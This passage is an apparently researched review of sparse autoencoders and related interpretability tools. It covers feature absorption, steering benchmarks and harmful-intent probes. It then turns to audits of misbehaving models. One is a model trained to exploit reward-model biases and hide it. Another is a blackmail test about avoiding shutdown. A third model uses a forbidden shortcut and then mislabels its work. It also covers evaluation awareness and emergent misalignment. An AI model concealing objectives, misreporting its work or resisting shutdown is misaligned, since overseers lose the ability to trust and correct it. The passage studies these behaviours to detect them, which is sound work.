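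### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

The sparsity penalty also causes feature absorption, the gaps in broad features that Matryoshka SAEs reduce. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this problem with the first letters of words. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" as a direction **s** and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction **t**, both with length 1. On most S words, the activation is **s**. On "short" it is **s** + **t**. The SAE has room for two features and can rebuild both activations perfectly in either of these ways:

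| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | **s** | **s** |
| Direction of the "short" feature | **t** | (**s** + **t**)/√2 |
| Activations on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 30% on "short" and changes nothing on other S words. A penalty on the *number* of active features also favors absorption, since one feature fires instead of two. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the S feature's encoder weights are **s** − **t**, its activation is 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

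Absorption works here because "short" always starts with S. If the direction **t** sometimes appeared without **s**, the absorbing feature would wrongly add **s**, and training would favor separate features for the two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another.

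They then found a real case in Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE. One feature fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activated its own feature. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature pointed along this direction only about a fifth as much as the S feature did. But it fired about five times as strongly as the S feature normally did, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

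Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter much more than ablating any other feature did. The effect almost disappeared when the team removed the part of the feature that pointed along the probe's direction before ablating it. The model therefore represented the S in "short", and the gap came from the SAE.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature takes its place.

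### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, present the strongest evidence that SAEs can find stable features. They start from the assumption that a model represents each text *x* as a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)**a**₁ + z₂(x)**a**₂ + … + z_M(x)**a**_M,

where each **a** is the direction of an atomic feature and each z is its strength. At most *K* strengths are above zero for any one text. Under some further conditions, they proved that no other dictionary can describe the model's representations exactly with a smaller *K*. A dictionary with fewer than *M* features would need at least 2*K* of them for some texts.

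Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom and never reconstruct perfectly. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the probability that atom *i* is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. An SAE with *m* features recovers atom *i* if

p_i ≥ C × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M),

where C is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. The sum is the average number of active atoms that are too rare for a place among the top *m*. If it were 0.02 and C were 2, the SAE would recover every atom that is active in at least 4% of texts. A larger dictionary makes the sum smaller, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

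Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A word for "sidewalk-tree" would be efficient but awkward for describing a tree anywhere else. If trees and sidewalks sometimes occur separately, that is a reason for a good small vocabulary to include "tree" and "sidewalk" instead.

The principle leads to three predictions. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different data should share the features common in both datasets. Large enough SAEs should have features for both broad concepts and their subtypes, even if the broad ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

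Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search or comparison, instead of predicting the next token. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs with 16,384 features trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and usually only about 1% did.

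The third prediction held for hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and the average results were best at the two largest sizes. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" in Google's model fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
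| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The broad feature broke up and then returned as the SAEs got larger. But the largest SAE also had 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the broad feature no longer broke up. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore cause much of the splitting.

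### Where the results conflict

Leask and colleagues found that features in large SAEs break down into simpler ones resembling those of small SAEs, while Peng and colleagues report the reverse. In Google's model, a feature in the 4,096-feature SAE mixed the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, but the 131,072-feature SAE had separate features for them. These accounts can't both describe what generally happens as SAEs grow.

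Both groups could be right about their own SAEs, because the number of active features differed. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, it stayed at about 42 to 44 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features. Peng and colleagues increased it as their dictionaries grew, and their theory predicts compound features when the limit on active features is too low. Training large SAEs on GPT-2 with more active features would help settle the question. But without an independent way to find the right number, supporters of the theory could blame any failed prediction on the wrong setting.

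The theory also conflicts with the explanation for absorption, but only under certain conditions. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every active concept has a strength of 1, so absorption doesn't reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary. Suppose that "short" is active at 1 but "starts with S" only at 0.4. The absorbing feature would then add 0.6 too much of **s**, and the S feature couldn't correct this because its activation can't be negative. Whether absorption lowers the SAE's training loss depends on how much the strengths vary and how heavily the SAE penalises an extra active feature.

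The results on repeated runs are easier to reconcile. Peng and colleagues got their 70% by matching dictionaries of 4,096 features against larger ones, which offer more candidates, and comparing only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose used much larger dictionaries of equal size and required the encoder and decoder to agree. The recovery principle guarantees recovery only of common atoms, so many rare features could change from run to run while the common ones stay. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs also recovered mostly the common directions. But their results with equally common directions show that training can also settle on a poor dictionary when a much better one exists. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

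Autoencoders from different runs can reconstruct activations well even when their features match poorly, because different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same activation. For the same reason, an editing test can succeed if it changes many features together. Neither good reconstruction nor a successful edit of this kind shows that a particular feature is a concept the model uses. Matching across runs is stronger evidence that a feature is not an accident of training, but the feature could still come from a pattern in the text. Peng and colleagues' comparison with PCA does not rule this out, and an untrained embedding model would be a better control. Their main tests also measure which features recur, not whether changing a feature alters what a model does. They list activations inside language models as a next step.

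Allowing more active features, as Peng and colleagues recommend for separating compound features, may make rare features less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature in a GPT-2 TopK SAE stays active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 128 lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Many rare features barely make the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them out. Some of these features may track wording itself and should change with a paraphrase, but Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between runs when more features were active.

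## Detection, steering and auditing with sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might still help people detect harmful requests, change what a model writes or find out why it misbehaves, even if their features aren't the model's true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random parts can come close to trained ones on the usual metrics. Practical tasks provide another test, because researchers can check whether an SAE does better than a simpler method.

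### Probes for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs help to detect requests with harmful intent. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector **x** by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harmful intent = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + b)).

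Training on labelled examples sets the weights **w** and the offset b. A total of 3 gives a probability of about 95%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%.

This kind of probe is dense, meaning it can use every coordinate of the activation. An SAE probe has the same form but uses the activations of a few features instead. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar data, because a dense probe can pick up any accidental difference between the two groups of training examples. In an early version of the data, for example, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. A probe limited to a few features, such as danger and violence, seemed less likely to learn such shortcuts.

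The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks (instructions designed to make a model comply with a harmful request) to some of these prompts. It also turned some alarming prompts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text. The team tested the probes on another 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

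The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

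Reconstruction error explains part of the gap. When the team trained a dense probe on the original SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information the probe needed to generalise. Harmful intent also may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and an SAE can have features for shortcuts as well as for the real signal.

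The comparison may understate how useful SAEs were. The team found the question-mark problem by looking at SAE features and then corrected the data for both kinds of probe. Without that correction, the dense probe might have learned the shortcut.

Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental SAE research after this experiment and other negative results, including the probing and steering studies described below. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" but kept them as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

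### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might have been a bad choice of task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including a dense linear probe.

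The team chose a method for each task using separate validation data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score would exaggerate their value. They then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

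The team expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. On average, SAE probes did not improve results in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than the dense probe when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase.

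An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline can account for part of such an advantage. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation from the whole text while the alternatives still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the team added to the alternatives a dense probe that also combined information from the whole text.

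SAEs uncovered errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it differed from the label were mislabelled. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was much more accurate than a dense probe. However, the team found that a dense probe could also have revealed that the dataset contained errors.

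*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that future SAEs might be useful even if current ones are not. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

### Steering against a prompt

Golden Gate Claude showed that changing a feature can dramatically alter a model's output, but a prompt can also make a model talk about a bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text.

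For each of 500 concepts per task, GPT-4o-mini helped create 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The simplest method to use these examples was difference in means, which takes

**w** = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

Adding a multiple of **w** to the model's activations steers it towards the concept, and the dot product of **w** with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, also learns one direction per concept but trains it for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights.

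A language model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as when a response mentions the bridge but ignores the question. The table gives averages across both models.

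| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The choice of concepts put SAEs at a disadvantage. The concepts were automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. If a description was wrong, the SAE steered with a feature that represented something else, while the other methods learned the described concept from examples. Using the training examples to choose SAE features fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts well but steered badly, so a direction that identifies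 a concept may be a poor way to produce it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the SAE results with better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired predicted the tag. They removed rare tags, as well as features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B roughly matched AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, though prompting remained better.

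This result does not show that SAEs and LoRA steer equally well, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and the SAEs on simpler ones that Jørgensen and Hansen had selected for matching features well. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler concepts. The more convincing evidence is that the gap between SAEs and prompting almost closed on the concept score alone, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

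### Predicting which features will steer

Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen only for the text they fire on often steered well too. But such features don't always steer well, as Anthropic showed in May 2026 with two features for the colour green. Both were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?", fired on similar text and directly favoured words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

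The two features influenced different later features. The effective one influenced features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other influenced features for hexadecimal colour codes, in which pure green is 00FF00. The researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would matter for a different question. When they asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the feature, the answer changed to 0000FF, the code for blue.

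They tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. The features came from a transcoder that spans several layers. The researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features by weight, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates by how likely they were to steer the model. The score was

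(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random guessing.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text, plus the tokens it directly favours | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions separated these features barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but even with all the information the score was much closer to guessing than to perfect. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and the researchers chose groups whose standard descriptions looked alike.

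They also used connections to study a safety test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

### Searching for an unknown concept

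In the probing and AxBench studies, researchers specified a concept before using the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to tasks where nobody knows the relevant concept in advance.

They see good reasons to expect SAEs to do badly with known concepts. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the activation it came from, so a probe with enough labelled data should do at least as well on the original activation. Prompting also works well for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a probe needs labels for a particular concept and a prompt has to name one, so neither produces a list of concepts that might explain a surprising result.

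An unreliable feature can also be good enough for discovery. Suppose a feature for surprise fires on half of all surprising headlines and predicts which headlines get more clicks. A detector built on it would miss half of the surprising headlines, but researchers can still use the feature to form the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks. They can then label every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis without using the SAE again.

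Peng and colleagues' main example that directly compares SAEs with other methods is a study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues. They trained an SAE on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selected features that predicted a result such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods such as prompting a language model or topic modelling, and people rated them more helpful. The result supports using SAEs to find patterns in text, but it provides little evidence about whether they can explain how a model works.

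SAEs should be compared with simple baselines for discovery too. SAE probes exposed dataset errors and shortcuts that nobody was looking for, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same problems by studying a dense probe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider steering and other work with known concepts more important than discovery, and that SAEs may yet become competitive there.

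### A feature for a toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from a narrow domain makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

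Nothing about car maintenance obviously explains this behaviour. To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out harmful answers, and average each feature's activation in each model.
2. Rank the features by how much fine-tuning increased their activation, and keep the top 1,000.
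3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the ten that most strongly produce misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Look at the text that activates those ten features and work out what they represent.

The most effective feature was one for a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misaligned answers. The first result partly follows from the search method, because the team selected features for their ability to cause misalignment. The suppression is stronger evidence, since it shows that the misaligned models' behaviour depends on the same direction.

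The feature also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, and sometimes revealed a problem before the usual tests did. After OpenAI's reasoning models were trained with rewards for bad advice, their written reasoning sometimes referred to a character such as a "bad boy persona", which is some independent support for the persona explanation. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

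This fits Peng and colleagues' argument well. The researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but did not have to guess that a persona was involved. Subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's would also give a direction, but it would mix everything the training changed. The SAE divided the change into parts that the researchers could inspect and test separately.

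### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a harder test of discovery, an auditing game. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

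Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Because the successful teams had several advantages at once, the game does not show how much SAEs contributed.

Trenton Bricken and other Anthropic researchers later had AI agents play the game. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained without them. So the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. In a real audit, the relevant text could be extremely rare, or the objective might not come from any particular set of documents.

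### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the SAE's list of features with a written description. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor uses only that text to rebuild the activation.

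1. Take an activation **h** from the model under study.
2. Have the verbalizer write a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Have the reconstructor turn the description into an activation **ĥ**.
4. Measure the squared error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖².
5. Train the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

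This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The NLA then explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60% to 80% after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

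The descriptions still contain many false claims. Given a passage about Korean history, an NLA might mention a historical source that does not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's internal processing are much harder to verify.

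For the auditing game, the team trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on generic text, without the synthetic documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the audited model and use different combinations of tools. The agent won if it discovered that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

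SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs helped agents find that connection but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents discovered. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often found the synthetic documents almost immediately, and NLAs provided no benefit.

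The NLA had an important advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out this knowledge. That is useful in an audit, but it makes it harder to tell whether a description reflects the contents of an activation or knowledge in the verbalizer's weights. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

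The auditing results suggest a limit to Peng and colleagues' argument. The hidden objective was an unknown concept, yet the SAE didn't help find it. An SAE can help find a concept only if its dictionary contains a suitable feature. Toxic characters are common in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data had a good chance of learning a feature for them. Bias in reward models is a much rarer subject. Templeton and colleagues also found that rare concepts often had no feature of their own in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

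### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has used both kinds of autoencoder to investigate its own models. In June 2026, it described a typical process for SAEs, in which researchers find a conversation with worrying behaviour, identify the important active features, and then use those features to monitor other conversations or trace causes. For the system card, the report released with Claude Opus 4.6, researchers narrowed the search for important features by comparing prompts that differed in the property they were studying.

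NLAs helped researchers investigate why early versions of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, and sometimes before the message contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with responses still in the original language.

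The audits also looked for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations in which users had allowed training on their data. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if the measure works. However, the researchers counted a response as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens produced such a description, so the percentages are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of how often the model recognises a test. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions referred to misleading a grader after the model had used a forbidden programming shortcut and labelled its work as not using one.

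An NLA generates roughly 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. SAEs and linear probes need much less compute. They can also help check an NLA's descriptions, as when Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator. The right answer to a sum was 491, the calculator returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced connections between features and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original problem onwards and influenced the final answer more than the calculator's result did.

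## Circuits built from features: subject-verb agreement and two-step recall

Tracing how one feature influences another, as Anthropic's researchers did with the faulty calculator, requires circuits whose nodes are features. Automated circuit discovery had produced circuits of heads, MLP blocks or neurons. SAEs identified many features but didn't show how they affect one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods.

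### Features and errors as nodes

For every layer of Pythia-70M, the team trained separate SAEs on the attention block's output, the MLP block's output and the residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions.

Marks and colleagues kept the part of each activation that the SAE misses:

**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**.

Here **ε** is the reconstruction error, and the other terms are the usual weighted sum of feature directions plus an offset. The two sides are equal, so the model computes exactly what it did before. Every feature and every error at each token position becomes a node in the computational graph. Nobody can interpret an error node, but including it shows how much of a behaviour depends on information outside the dictionary. In these SAEs, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

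The graph has too many nodes to patch one at a time, so the team estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, using ten points between the node's two values.

### One pair of sentences

The main test was subject-verb agreement. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric is

m = ln P(are) − ln P(is).

Suppose that after "The teacher", the model assigns "are" one-twentieth the probability of "is", so m = ln(1/20) ≈ −3.0. A node's attribution score estimates how much m would rise if the node took the value it has after "The teachers". The numbers below are invented.

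| Feature | Value after "teacher" | Value after "teachers" | Average gradient of m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Singular nouns | 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Education | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Patching the plural feature alone would raise m to about −1.0, making "are" e^−1 ≈ 0.37 times as likely as "is". The education feature scores zero because its value is the same in both sentences. An error node's change and gradient are both vectors, and its score is their dot product.

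The team averaged the scores over many pairs, kept the nodes whose scores exceeded a threshold in either direction, and then selected edges in a similar way. They did this for four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Example | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
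| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

In the last two, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. Researchers still use these structures as a benchmark. Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution on them in 2026.

### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

Circuits with fewer than 100 features and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed the model's performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

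The comparison favours features in two ways. An error node counts as one node, just as a neuron does, although it is an entire vector and a neuron is a single number. Some of the feature circuits' success also came from these error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Removing the residual stream's error nodes made the circuits perform much worse, while removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

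The other problem is that Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, including the residual stream, rather than only for the units in an MLP block's hidden layer. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the experiment with hidden-layer neurons.

Crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features in the circuits as more interpretable than random features.

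The team also examined one circuit closely, for agreement across a relative clause. They raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to read by hand. One of the circuit's two pathways detects whether the subject is singular or plural and favours matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the clause boundary to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Much of the same circuit handles prepositional phrases, which suggests that the model treats the two structures similarly. But the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they account for about a fifth of the model's performance.

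### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change how a model generalises. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

The method, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

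1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

The team judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, such as those that favour words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

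| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The team couldn't run SHIFT with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove. Even with that advantage, the result was much worse.

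This is a more useful result for SAEs than most of the probing experiments, where a dense probe could be trained on suitable examples. The method still relies on somebody recognising an unintended signal. Gender is clearly irrelevant to whether a person is a nurse, but a subtler shortcut might look like a legitimate part of the task.

The team then chose behaviours automatically by clustering passages on which Pythia-70M behaved similarly, and found circuits for thousands of clusters. One cluster, in which the model predicts "to", combined two skills, though it had seemed to involve only one. One feature predicts "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another predicts it after the object of a verb or preposition. The team left evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

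### Why MLP blocks get in the way

A gradient describes only how one feature affects another on a particular prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on the other side of an MLP block. Patching can confirm the connection on one prompt, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature would fail to activate it in another sentence.

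An SAE feature usually involves very many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another therefore changes when a different prompt activates a different set of neurons. Averaging over many prompts hides this variation without explaining it.

A transcoder replaces the block instead of describing its activations. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP block's *input* **x** and tries to produce the block's *output*:

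loss = ‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ Σ f_i,

where TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction **e**, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction **d**, which it adds to the residual stream. When an earlier feature *i* acts directly on a later feature *j* at the same token, its contribution is

f_i × (**d**_i · **e**_j).

Only f_i depends on the prompt. If the Polish surname feature has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the feature contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input. On a prompt without Polish surnames, it contributes 0, but the connection still has a weight of 0.5. Researchers can compute these weights for every earlier feature without running a prompt.

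The same idea can show which tokens directly activate a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from GPT-2 Small's first MLP block and multiplied its encoder direction by the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could guess that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones, before looking at any text that activated it.

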